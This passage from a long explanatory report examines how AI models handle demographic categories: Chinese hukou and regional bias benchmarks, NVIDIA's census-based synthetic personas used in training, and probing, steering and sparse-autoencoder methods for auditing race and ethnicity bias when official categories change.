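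Huang and Xiong included household registration in *CBBQ*, a Chinese bias benchmark from 2024. They wrote 170 templates on the subject, drawing on Chinese research articles about discrimination, and filled them with different names and groups to produce 17,400 questions. Many of the questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct answer is "can't tell". All ten Chinese models they tested showed strong biases across various categories, but those models are now several generations old.

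In *GeWu*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues built a harder test from the same categories. They used DeepSeek-V3 to add detail to CBBQ's short scenarios, then asked 11 Chinese models to choose one of two groups or "cannot determine". The bias score is the total probability a model gives to the two groups, so 0 means complete neutrality. These are the scores for four of the larger models.

| Model | Household registration, CBBQ scenarios | Household registration, GeWu scenarios | Region, GeWu scenarios |
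|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Household registration scored highest, or tied for highest, among the 14 categories in nine of the 11 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that developers have put more effort into preventing bias on publicly sensitive subjects such as religion, which had the lowest scores in most models.

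These scores show whether the models chose an applicant, not which one they chose. A model that picked the rural applicant half the time would score the same as one that always did. The added detail may also affect the choice. In an example about gender, the woman has a degree from a leading university and the man has built popular apps, so a model could choose either for reasons unrelated to gender. The high scores for hukou justify further investigation, but they do not measure prejudice against people with rural registration.

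More recent work on region comes closer to the part of hukou that survives. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to choose between two people who differed only in which of China's 34 provincial regions they came from. They tested every pair of regions in both orders on nine tasks, such as hiring and choosing whom to trust. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none. The models tended to favor people from richer regions, especially in decisions about work.

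A forced choice can make a slight preference look absolute, since a model that leans a little towards Shanghai may pick it every time. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, used ratings from 1 to 5 instead. When five leading models estimated how many people held a stereotype about gender, region or occupation, naming the target group raised the rating by 0.80 points. When the same stereotypes appeared in decisions about jobs, loans and housing, the effect was close to zero. Most people who checked the materials thought the two tasks were not equivalent, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that a high score on a quiz about hukou may not predict how a model would treat Wei's job application.

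Some tests leave out hukou where it would matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in medical cases given to three Chinese models. It did not vary hukou registration, although this can affect which insurance a migrant has and how much it pays.

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models still divide people into agricultural and non-agricultural types. The benchmark scores can't show this, because they combine all questions about household registration into one number. Using the old types would not always be a mistake. A woman who is 60 today spent most of her life under them, and they may have affected her schooling, her job and now her pension.

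A child born in 2020 would make a better test. Researchers could describe the child's family and village, add either "agricultural hukou" or "registered in the village", and ask the model to predict the child's schooling and future work. The old hukou type should not change the predictions, because the state abolished it before the child was born. If the predictions did change, the model would be using an outdated category or treating the phrase as a sign that the family was poor. Including the family's income in both descriptions would help to separate these explanations.

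### When people are missing from the totals

Some models use a place only as a label. life2vec had a token for each municipality and learned from what happened to the people recorded there, so wrong addresses would have affected it, but an error in the municipality's total population would not. Similarly, the Swedish models that predicted moves could learn only from moves that people had registered.

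Many other models use statistics about a place, such as its crime rate or income per head. Each statistic is a total divided by the population, and the two numbers can follow different residence rules. Suppose a town has 50,000 residents and 400 burglaries a year, or 8 per 1,000 people. If a census leaves out 10,000 residents who have no green card, but the police still record burglaries of their homes, the calculated rate rises to 10 per 1,000. An insurer's model using that rate would overestimate the town's burglary risk by a quarter.

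The proposed American rule would remove the most people from the counts of places with many immigrants, so a model would learn that these places have more crime, illness and traffic per person than they do. If every town's count fell by the same percentage, all the rates would rise together and comparisons between towns would still be right.

Registration can cause larger errors. A Chinese city might have 4 million registered residents, 6 million migrants like Wei, and an annual output of 1 trillion yuan. Its output per head would be 250,000 yuan if an analyst divided by the registered population, but 100,000 yuan if divided by everyone who lives there. Using registered populations would also make the villages the migrants left look poorer and more crowded than they are.

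Tests of what models know about places can have the same fault. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) used more than 12,000 questions drawn from census data, local news and social media. If a future census left residents out, a model would lose marks on a test like this for giving a town's true population and gain them for repeating the census figure.

Developers can correct some of these errors. The Census Bureau publishes separate counts of people in prisons, so developers can subtract them from a county's total. School enrolment or electricity use can show that a Chinese city has far more people than its register lists. Developers would find it harder to add back the residents whom the proposed American rule would remove, unless the Bureau also published a count of them.

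## Synthetic people built from census tables for training language models

Developers also use census tables to create synthetic people. The chip maker NVIDIA bases some of the training data for its Nemotron language models on Nemotron-Personas, a free collection of personas, or short descriptions of synthetic people, whose ages, jobs and home towns follow official statistics. If a developer asks a language model for 10,000 customer queries without further detail, many will be alike. Asking for one from a retired electrician in Pittsburgh and the next from a graduate student in Bengaluru should produce more variety.

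NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), which announced the first release, credits the Chinese company Tencent with popularising the technique earlier through a set of a billion personas. NVIDIA added census statistics as the source of each person's basic facts. The first release had 100,000 synthetic Americans, and by August 2026 the collection covered ten countries. Its advertised sizes count descriptions, so the "6 million" American personas are one million people with six descriptions each.

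### From a table to a biography

NVIDIA first chooses official tables for each country. For South Korea, its *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended* lists census tables on region and occupation, court data on names, data from health check-ups, and a survey of eating habits.

The next step uses a probabilistic graphical model, a diagram of which fields depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each dependency. To create a person, the software might first draw a district, a sex and an age. If it draws a 67-year-old woman, it then draws her marital status from the probabilities for women of that age in that district, and continues through education and occupation. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* explains that drawing every field independently would produce nonsense, such as a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years.

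The software also draws five personality scores, for traits such as openness and conscientiousness, from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each score falls into one of five bands, from "very low" to "very high". Each band has a fixed description for each trait, so 25 short texts describe every personality in the collection. NVIDIA uses the same bell curve for everyone, so synthetic pensioners and synthetic students are equally conscientious on average.

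A language model then receives the person's name, sex, age, occupation, location and personality descriptions, and writes a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies for them. In a second pass, it turns these into separate descriptions of the person as, for example, a worker, a patient, a traveller and a cook. For most countries, NVIDIA used GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights.

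Finally, software validates the results. NVIDIA describes one check in detail, a format check that confirms every required field is present and has the right type. This check would not catch an implausible biography, such as that of a surgeon who left school at 12. NVIDIA also mentions other validators and evaluators but doesn't explain what they test.

### The models trained with the personas

The best-documented case is Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. NVIDIA used personas at several points in its training:

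- **Using tools.** One language model plays a user, with a persona drawn from the American set, and another plays an assistant that has to call the right software tools. NVIDIA generated 1.5 million simulated conversations this way. The main stage of fine-tuning used over 7 million samples of all kinds.
- **Reading long documents.** NVIDIA joined many American persona records into one long text and asked questions that required combining them.
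- **Logic problems.** Random personas varied the scenarios, so that not every puzzle was about Alice and Bob.
- **Refusing unsafe requests.** Personas seeded prompts on sensitive subjects that the model should decline.
- **General chat.** Personas supplied the people asking the questions, for Super and for the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano.

The personas' fields probably affect the model most directly in the long documents. NVIDIA computed the correct answers to questions about these documents by running database queries on the records, so it could ask how many people were widowed but not how many were raising a partner's child. The fields have less influence in the simulated conversations because fine-tuning scored the model only on its own output, so it learned to respond to these users more than to write like them.

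NVIDIA also used the Japanese personas to generate training data for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Japanese, a small model it released in February 2026. The personas' link to NVIDIA's larger 2026 model is indirect. According to the technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, that model reused Super's safety data, which NVIDIA translated into six more languages, and followed Super's method for long documents. GamesBeat's *Japanese companies embrace Nvidia Nemotron open models* reports that the Japanese company NTT Data used the personas to expand the training data for its tsuzumi 2 model.

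### Race, religion and caste in five countries

The collection has an open version and an extended one for NVIDIA's own software. NVIDIA's *Person Sampling in Data Designer* lists the extended fields. The table's last column gives the census date where NVIDIA's data descriptions include one.

| Country | Race or ethnicity | Religion | Caste | Census date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ethnic background | No | No | Not given |
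| India | No | Yes | No | 2011 |
| Japan | No | No | No | Not given |
| Singapore | Ethnic background | Yes | No | 2024 |
| Brazil | Race | Yes | No | Not given |

Singapore takes a full census every ten years, most recently in 2020, so the 2024 date in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_SG)* (2026) may refer to newer official estimates.

NVIDIA rarely explains why a field is missing. Japan's census does not ask about race or religion, and the American census does not ask about religion, which probably explains those gaps. The open version for India leaves out religion "given the emphasis on personas", according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)*. This reason is odd, because religion affects what many people eat, celebrate and believe. NVIDIA also describes religious personas as mainly of interest to business clients, so the omission may be partly commercial.

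NVIDIA's descriptions of the American data are inconsistent. The list of extended fields includes "ethnic background", but the schema in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) does not. The same page still describes the data as more representative by ethnicity. When the field is missing, the writing model has to infer cultural background from other clues, such as the name and the town.

NVIDIA gives no reason for leaving out caste. The 2011 census could have supplied shares for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, though not for named castes. Caste can still enter through surnames, which NVIDIA took from electoral rolls. NVIDIA describes how names are distributed by state but mentions no link between surname and occupation. If there is none, a synthetic person named Paswan is as likely to be a judge as one with a Brahmin surname of the same age, sex and district. However, the model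 that writes the biographies receives the surname and may add a background it associates with that name, so caste inequality could appear in the biographies even if it is absent from the fields.

The personas for all five countries have a sex field with two values, male and female. For the United States and Japan, NVIDIA explains that the census has no comprehensive statistics on gender. India's 2011 census had a third code for sex, which is missing from the personas.

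The Indian census dates from 2011, which causes other problems. Telangana became a state in 2014, so NVIDIA had to build a crosswalk assigning the old districts of Andhra Pradesh to the two present states. The synthetic people still have the age structure of 2011. The census tables also have only 26 broad groups of occupations. NVIDIA expanded these to about 3,000 job titles from an official list and used a language model to help estimate how common each title is, so the distribution of jobs is partly the model's estimate. People whom the census calls "non-workers" all get "No Occupation", whether they are students, pensioners or homemakers.

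### How a link between two fields disappears

Official tables usually cross only a few fields at a time. Let a be a group, such as women aged 25 to 34 in one district. Let b be whether a woman has a degree, and c whether she is a teacher. The correct way to sample a person is:

p(a, b, c) = p(a) p(b|a) p(c|a, b)

The last term is the chance of being a teacher for someone in that group with that level of education. If the statistical office has published degrees by group and occupations by group, but not occupations by degree within each group, a developer does not know this term. The usual substitute is p(c|a), which gives:

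p(a) p(b|a) p(c|a)

A woman's degree now has no effect on her chance of being a teacher. In statistical terms, b and c are independent given a.

Suppose the group has 1,000 women, of whom 200 have degrees and 100 are teachers, and that 90 of the teachers have degrees. The formula gives 20% × 10% = 2% of the women, or 20, as teachers with degrees.

| | Real women | Synthetic women |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers with a degree | 90 | 20 |
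| Teachers without a degree | 10 | 80 |
| Others with a degree | 110 | 180 |
| Others without a degree | 790 | 720 |

The synthetic women match both published tables exactly, with 200 graduates and 100 teachers. But 80% of the synthetic teachers have no degree, compared with 10% of the real ones. Among real women, graduates are 36 times as likely as non-graduates to be teachers (45% against 1.25%), while among the synthetic women the two groups are equally likely to be teachers.

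Generating more people would not restore the link, because the tables do not contain it. They are consistent with any number of graduate teachers from 0 to 100. A fair defense of the formula is that it does not add links the tables give no evidence for. Some of the overall association also remains, because the formula preserves differences between groups. If one district has many graduates and many teachers, and another has few of either, graduates across the two districts will still be more likely to teach than non-graduates.

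A complete table is rarely practical. One covering India's 640 districts, two sexes, ten age bands, eight levels of education and 2,900 occupations would need about 300 million cells. *A simple recipe for private synthetic data generation* describes the common solution of using a manageable subset of the joint distributions and accepting the assumptions this brings. A developer could also estimate the missing term from a survey that records degree and occupation for the same people, though the estimates for small groups would have wide margins of error.

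NVIDIA acknowledges that it makes such assumptions and gives these examples. The Japanese one is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (ja_JP)*.

| Country | Fields treated as unrelated | Once these are known |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Occupation and ZIP code | Education, age, sex |
| India | Occupation and degree | District, age, sex |
| Singapore | Occupation and degree | District, age, sex |
| Japan | Occupation and education | Prefecture, sex |

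Under the American assumption, a 45-year-old man with a high school education is as likely to be a coal miner in Manhattan as in West Virginia. For the Korean data, NVIDIA instead assumes that sex and field of study each affect a person's detailed occupation, but not in combination. If an engineering degree leads to an engineering job more often for men than for women, the synthetic population will not reflect that difference.

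The writing model may detect a mismatch between fields. Given a teacher with no degree, it could invent a late career change or ignore the missing degree. What it learned in training might restore some links between fields in the prose, but the fields themselves would not change, nor would any answers computed from them.

### More accurate totals, but no one outside the form

Census grounding has an advantage over letting a language model make people up, because sampling from tables fixes each group's share in advance. GPT-4 put far too many characters from General castes in the stories that Seth and colleagues analysed. NVIDIA reports that its synthetic Americans follow the country's uneven age structure, whereas a language model alone typically produces a bell curve. It adds that no language model it tested could match the data's shares of graduates by state.

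These comparisons test the part of the method most likely to succeed. A sampler that draws from a table of graduates by state should reproduce that table, just as the synthetic women above included the right number of graduates. A harder test would compare the personas with real people on a combination of fields that NVIDIA did not use, such as degree by occupation within a district.

The drawback is that every synthetic person fits the form. Ines would be "never married" and a midwife at a single address. The marital status field has no value for living with a partner, and no field links her to Daniel or his daughter. A real register has similar gaps, but the people in it have lives beyond what it records. A synthetic midwife has only her fields and whatever the writing model adds. NVIDIA instructs the model to add details consistent with those fields, so it is unlikely to give her a second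 home or a stepdaughter.

This matters more when more of the training data starts from personas. Super's pretraining covered 25 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, which includes many people with lives like Ines's. A small model fine-tuned mainly on persona-based conversations would have less of this text to offset the personas.

NVIDIA's evidence does not show whether the personas make a model's output more varied or more stereotyped. The company promises more inclusive and varied responses, and its *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) claims "performance parity with real data" without giving figures. As evidence of variety, NVIDIA points to the many clusters that appear when it maps the professional descriptions. These clusters show that the personas differ from one another, but a model trained on them could still give everyone similar answers. NVIDIA also reports that its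 small Japanese model came first on a Japanese leaderboard. But its tutorial for the model, *Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2-Japanese の推論チュートリアル*, credits both the persona-based data and the design of the earlier model it builds on, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the personas.

Census tables determine how many elderly rural widows a synthetic population includes, which should add people whom a language model would otherwise neglect. But the model that writes the descriptions may give thousands of these widows the same garden and the same church choir. NVIDIA instructs the model to avoid stereotypes, but also never to mention a person's heritage directly and to convey it through practices and traditions instead. The model therefore has to choose practices that readers will recognise as typical of the group, which is close to how the ImplicitBBQ test signals caste with a sacred thread.

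An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would train four copies of one model on the same number of conversations each. The first copy's conversations would use no personas, the second's would be seeded with personas invented by a language model, the third's with census-based personas, and the fourth's with the census fields alone, without the biographies. If the third copy gave more stereotyped answers than the fourth, the biographies would be the likely cause.

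Avoiding stereotypes can also conflict with accuracy. NVIDIA says it took special care not to reinforce socio-economic stereotypes about ethnicity and religion in its Singapore personas, but does not explain how. One way would be to remove the link between ethnicity and education. Chat data might be better without that link, but NVIDIA also recommends using personas to test whether AI systems are fair, for example by auditing loan models. Suppose 60% of one ethnic group and 30% of another have degrees, and a lender approves only graduates. The real gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points. If the personas lacked the link, both groups would have the same share of graduates, and the audit would find no gap.

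## Auditing a model's internal representations when categories change

Auditors usually look for unfair treatment by comparing the groups on an official form, so they can miss a gap within one of those groups. Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and the auditor's file records race under the 1997 US standard, which counts people of Middle Eastern origin as white. The 2024 standard gives them their own category, but an audit using the older file could miss a gap between them and other applicants recorded as white.

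| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 1997 standard | 1,000 | 590 | 59% |
| White, 2024 standard | 950 | 570 | 60% |
| Middle Eastern or North African, 2024 standard | 50 | 20 | 40% |

With the old labels, the auditor sees one group with a 59% approval rate. The gap of 20 percentage points appears only under the new category.

An auditor who has the new labels can find this gap from the lender's decisions alone. An auditor without them could look for the division in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes an application, but the most common tool for this, a probing classifier, also needs labels. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers have to choose a property before they can train a probe, so they can only probe for properties that someone has annotated and that they already expect to matter.

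### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe, researchers run a model on many texts, save the activations h from one layer, and fit a simple classifier that predicts each text's label from h. For a yes-or-no label, a linear probe computes:

p(yes | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w, then adds the results and a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability is about 82%. Training the probe adjusts w and b but leaves the model unchanged. The weights w also define a concept direction, like those that life2vec's developers calculated for sex and occupation.

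If the probe is accurate on texts it has not seen, a simple rule can recover the label from the activations, but this does not show that the model uses the label. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for a property, so the property could not have helped the model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. Probes can even recover a good deal of information from networks with random weights.

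Nor does an accurate probe show whether the model makes finer distinctions. Imagine a model that represents each loan applicant by two numbers.

| Applicant | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| White, not Middle Eastern | 1 | 0 |
| Middle Eastern | 1 | 1 |

A probe trained on the 1997 labels can separate black from white applicants perfectly using only the first number, so it would do equally well on a model that had no second number. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the model distinguishes Middle Eastern applicants, even if the second number is the reason for their low approval rate.

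A low score is hard to interpret too. The model may not represent the property, or may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

### Control tasks and interventions

A probe may also score well because it has memorised its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned every word a random part of speech, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising which word has which. Hewitt and Liang call a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones its selectivity.

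| Probe | Real labels, % correct | Random labels, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was barely more accurate on the real labels and also learned most of the random ones, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

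Researchers have since adapted these controls to other kinds of data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success on a task. Success depended partly on an activation's position in the reasoning, so one control shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, which shows that they had learned more than position.

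An auditor could use the same idea to separate ethnicity from place. Shuffling the ethnic labels among applicants from the same district keeps each district's ethnic make-up but breaks the link between labels and individuals. If a probe does as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, it is probably detecting the district. As a second control, the auditor could assign each surname a random ethnic group to measure how much the probe gains from memorising surnames.

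Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing the model's activations and checking how the output changes. They can shift an activation along a concept direction (steering) or remove its component along that direction (ablation). If loan approvals then rise or fall, the decisions depend on something that lies along that direction.

If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may still hold the same information elsewhere. According to the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating a single direction "is not a necessity test". Training a new probe after the ablation can reveal whether the label is still there. Belinkov describes an experiment that repeated this training and removal until little of the property remained. Some properties that probes could read easily mattered little to the model's own task.

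### Experiments on race and gender directions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to make hiring decisions fairer by editing activations. They took a model's average activation for texts about white people and for texts about black people, and used the difference, after rescaling, as a race direction u. They found a gender direction in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to a neutral point on each direction:

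v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. After the edit, every activation is at position m along that direction.

Karvonen and Marks used real résumés and changed the candidates' names. Four models with publicly available weights treated black and white candidates almost equally when given simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts also described a real company and its culture, the models favoured black candidates by up to 11 percentage points. They also favoured women over men, though usually by less. Editing the models' internal directions for race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the directions came from texts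 with more direct clues. It lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they studied only the categories black, white, male and female. This limit would matter a great deal in the two-number model. If 5% of the white sample is Middle Eastern, the white average is (1, 0.05) and the black average is (0, 0), so the race direction lies almost exactly along the first number. The edit would remove the difference between those averages but keep 99.9% of the distance between Middle Eastern and other white applicants. An auditor using the 1997 labels would then conclude that the edit had worked. This result comes from an invented model, and nobody appears to have tested it on a real one.

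Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to decide on university applications from invented students whose names suggested one of four racial groups. They then searched the model's activations, which have 2,048 numbers each, for a "race subspace" of 500 directions. Swapping this part of the activation between two applicants was meant to have the same effect as swapping their names. At the best layer, it produced the same decision as a name swap 85% of the time.

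Next, they replaced every applicant's values in the subspace with the average across all races. The table shows the percentage of each group that Gemma admitted. The last two rows show the results of using the subspace on applications that Nguyen and Tan had rewritten as bulleted lists.

| Application format | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text, before averaging | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
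| Running text, after averaging | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Bulleted list, before averaging | 42.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| Bulleted list, after averaging | 1.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

On running text, averaging cut the largest gap from 12 points to 5, though it also moved black applicants from last place to first. On bulleted lists, it made Gemma reject almost everyone. A direction that an auditor finds with one form may therefore be useless or harmful on another form with the same facts. The four groups are also still a fixed list, with none for Middle Eastern names, so Nguyen and Tan could not tell where Gemma placed those names.

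Models can also represent people differently by race even when their decisions barely differ. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of black or white Americans. The model approved 27.1% of applications with typically black names and 27.3% of those with typically white names. But the average difference in activations between paired applications grew from layer to layer and shrank only at the last one.

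Tripathy and Buckmann then added a multiple of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. At the middle layers, the largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for rejected applicants with black names in the opposite direction produced few approvals. Qwen2.5 14B had a different asymmetry, in which approvals for black names were the easiest to overturn, and Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result.

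The strongest push was 40 times the average difference, far more than any real change of name would cause. Large enough pushes in many other directions might also disrupt a decision. To check this, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with differences between names associated with the same race, which had much less effect. But these differences were also smaller, so the pushes may have been weaker. The experiment is good evidence that the model encodes something related to race that can affect its decisions, but weaker evidence that it would affect them in normal use.

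An audit that covers only race and gender, the categories researchers usually test, can miss a penalty against another group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) examined alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and fair. This training moved the models' internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and moved those of race and gender towards higher odds. The models then favoured women and black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

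*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise rather than for a group. In a hiring task, candidates' positions along this direction varied by race and gender, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. Steering the models along it changed how many candidates they hired. This approach suits an auditor who has an incomplete list of groups, because the direction does not depend on the list. The auditor still needs group labels to compare the groups' positions.

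### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for structure in activations before anyone supplies labels. It is a small network that turns each activation x into a much longer list z, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common formula for the quantity that training minimises:

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, so the first term measures the rebuilding error. The second term adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which penalises the network for using many of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each position in z is called a feature. A single text involves only a few of all possible concepts, so researchers hope that each feature will come to represent one concept. In an early experiment, one feature responded to Arabic text.

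Someone then has to work out what each feature represents, usually by having another language model describe the texts that activate it most. These descriptions can reintroduce familiar categories. If a feature responds to Lebanese and Egyptian surnames, the describing model might call it "Arabic names", "Middle Eastern names" or "foreign names", and the only way to tell which is right would be to read the texts.

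In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found many feature descriptions that did not fit medical text. One feature was described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital records it responded to heart valve replacements.

In the main experiment, the researchers ran two Gemma 2 models on hospital discharge summaries, only 4.3% of which mentioned race, and looked for the features that best predicted whether a patient was black or white. The top feature responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

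Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the explanations the models wrote after steering mentioned race.

Switching the feature off reduced stereotypes in a simple task. In the smaller model's descriptions of patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were black. The share fell to 64% when the prompt included a warning against stereotypes, and to 46% when the researchers switched the feature off. In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from notes, switching off all the race features changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%.

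The autoencoders used no racial labels, but the search through their features relied on them. Ahsan and Wallace kept only black and white patients because there were too few of any other race. Each autoencoder had about 16,000 features, and some could have represented other groups without anyone looking for them.

The features can also be unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known failures. Some features are "dead" and never respond to anything. Several features may duplicate one another, or one concept may split into many. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, as if a feature for white people stopped responding to the Irish because a separate Irish feature responded instead. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features, so an auditor should check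 that a feature reappears before relying on it.

A search that finds nothing is also inconclusive. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders on the mortgage applications and found no feature for race, although steering had worked. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to isolate it.

Sparse autoencoders also do poorly when a researcher already knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues report that *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found them no better than ordinary probes across 113 classification tasks. This is unsurprising, because a rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original. Peng and colleagues argue that the method is more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. An auditor can therefore use the autoencoder's features to suggest new groups, then label texts for those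 groups directly and test them without the autoencoder.

### Using category changes as tests

Auditors rarely know which groups their labels hide, so they can't tell how well a search for hidden groups works. A past change of categories gives them a known answer to check against. They can test whether the model already distinguished people whom the old list merged and the new list separates. The table sets out an audit based on this idea and separates existing methods from additions that nobody appears to have tried.

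| Step | Published practice | Untested proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the labels | Explain where a dataset's categories come from | Record the schema version for every dataset |
| Probe twice | Use probes, controls and interventions | Use old and new labels for the same people |
| Compare crosswalks | Translate official totals between schemes | Compare the official translation with the model's, in both directions |
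| Allow other answers | Ask open-ended questions | Compare open answers with answers from the old and new lists |
| Search without labels | Use sparse autoencoders or clustering | Check whether the search finds a group that later got its own category |

A record of the schema version should include the wording of the question, who answered it, the edit rules and the date, because the same category name can cover different people in different files. For example, the 2020 census recoding put many people who had ticked only one race into the "multiracial" group. Without this record, an auditor could mistake a change in coding for a change in the model.

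The second step needs dual-coded data, records of the same people classified under both an old and a new scheme. The lender's auditor could create them by asking the 1,000 white applicants about their origins. One probe would separate white from black applicants under the 1997 labels, and another would separate Middle Eastern from other white applicants. If the second probe always predicted "not Middle Eastern", it would be right 95% of the time. The auditor should therefore use balanced accuracy, which would score such a probe at 50%.

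If the second probe clearly outperforms its controls, the model separates the two groups, even though the old label does not. The auditor could then move the activations along the direction that separates the groups, to the midpoint between them. If the approval gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, the decisions probably depend on that direction. The groups may also differ in income or debt, so the auditor should repeat the test on pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

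For the third step, the auditor needs a crosswalk in each direction. Going from the 2024 standard to the 1997 one is simple, because all 50 Middle Eastern applicants are recoded as white. Going the other way, each white applicant has a 95% chance of staying white and a 5% chance of being recoded as Middle Eastern.

The auditor can then check whether the model's categories match the official rule. A probe for the old categories, trained without any Middle Eastern people, might classify 30 of the 50 as white and 20 as something else. The model's "white" category would be narrower than the government's in 1997, presumably because the model learned from text in which people used the word differently. A probe for "Middle Eastern" might also pick out some applicants recorded as Asian in the old file, which would suggest that the model's boundary between those two categories differs from the official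 one too.

In the fourth step, the auditor asks the model to describe an applicant's background three times, with the old list, with the new list and with no list. Scoring only listed answers, as Dasanaike did with American voters, would hide more specific replies. If the model answers "Lebanese" without a list and "white" with the old one, the prompt made the answer less specific. The auditor should count refusals separately and compare the answers with the probes, because a model may hold information that it does not state.

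The last step could be a blind test. One team would get the model and the 1997 labels, and would look for features that predict denials among applicants labeled white. A second team would then use the 2024 labels to check whether any of those features picked out Middle Eastern people. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) describes another possible method, "cohort discovery", which uses pattern detection to find groups with poor outcomes without naming their demographic traits.

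A team that had heard of the new Middle Eastern category would know what to look for, so a less familiar change would make a fairer test. For a model that handles jobs, auditors could use Sweden's division of its scrap-recycling code into four. They could also use a change that should make no difference, such as the renaming of "gender" columns as "sex" in American health data. If a language model's decisions change when only the column's name does, the model is responding to the wording.

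### Bridged race estimates and the errors in a crosswalk

American health statisticians have already built a crosswalk between two standards for recording race. From 2000, people could tick more than one race in the census, but many states' death certificates still allowed only one. The National Center for Health Statistics needed deaths and population in the same categories to calculate death rates, so it estimated how multiracial people would have answered the old single-race question. It published the results as bridged race estimates until its 2020 series.

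The estimates relied on dual-coded data from the National Health Interview Survey, which let people name several races and then asked those who did which one best described them. Statisticians modeled how this choice varied with age, sex, Hispanic origin and place, then used the model to divide the multiracial people in the census among the four old race categories. If the model gave people who ticked white and American Indian an 80% chance of choosing white, 1,000 such people would add 800 to the white total and 200 to the American Indian total.

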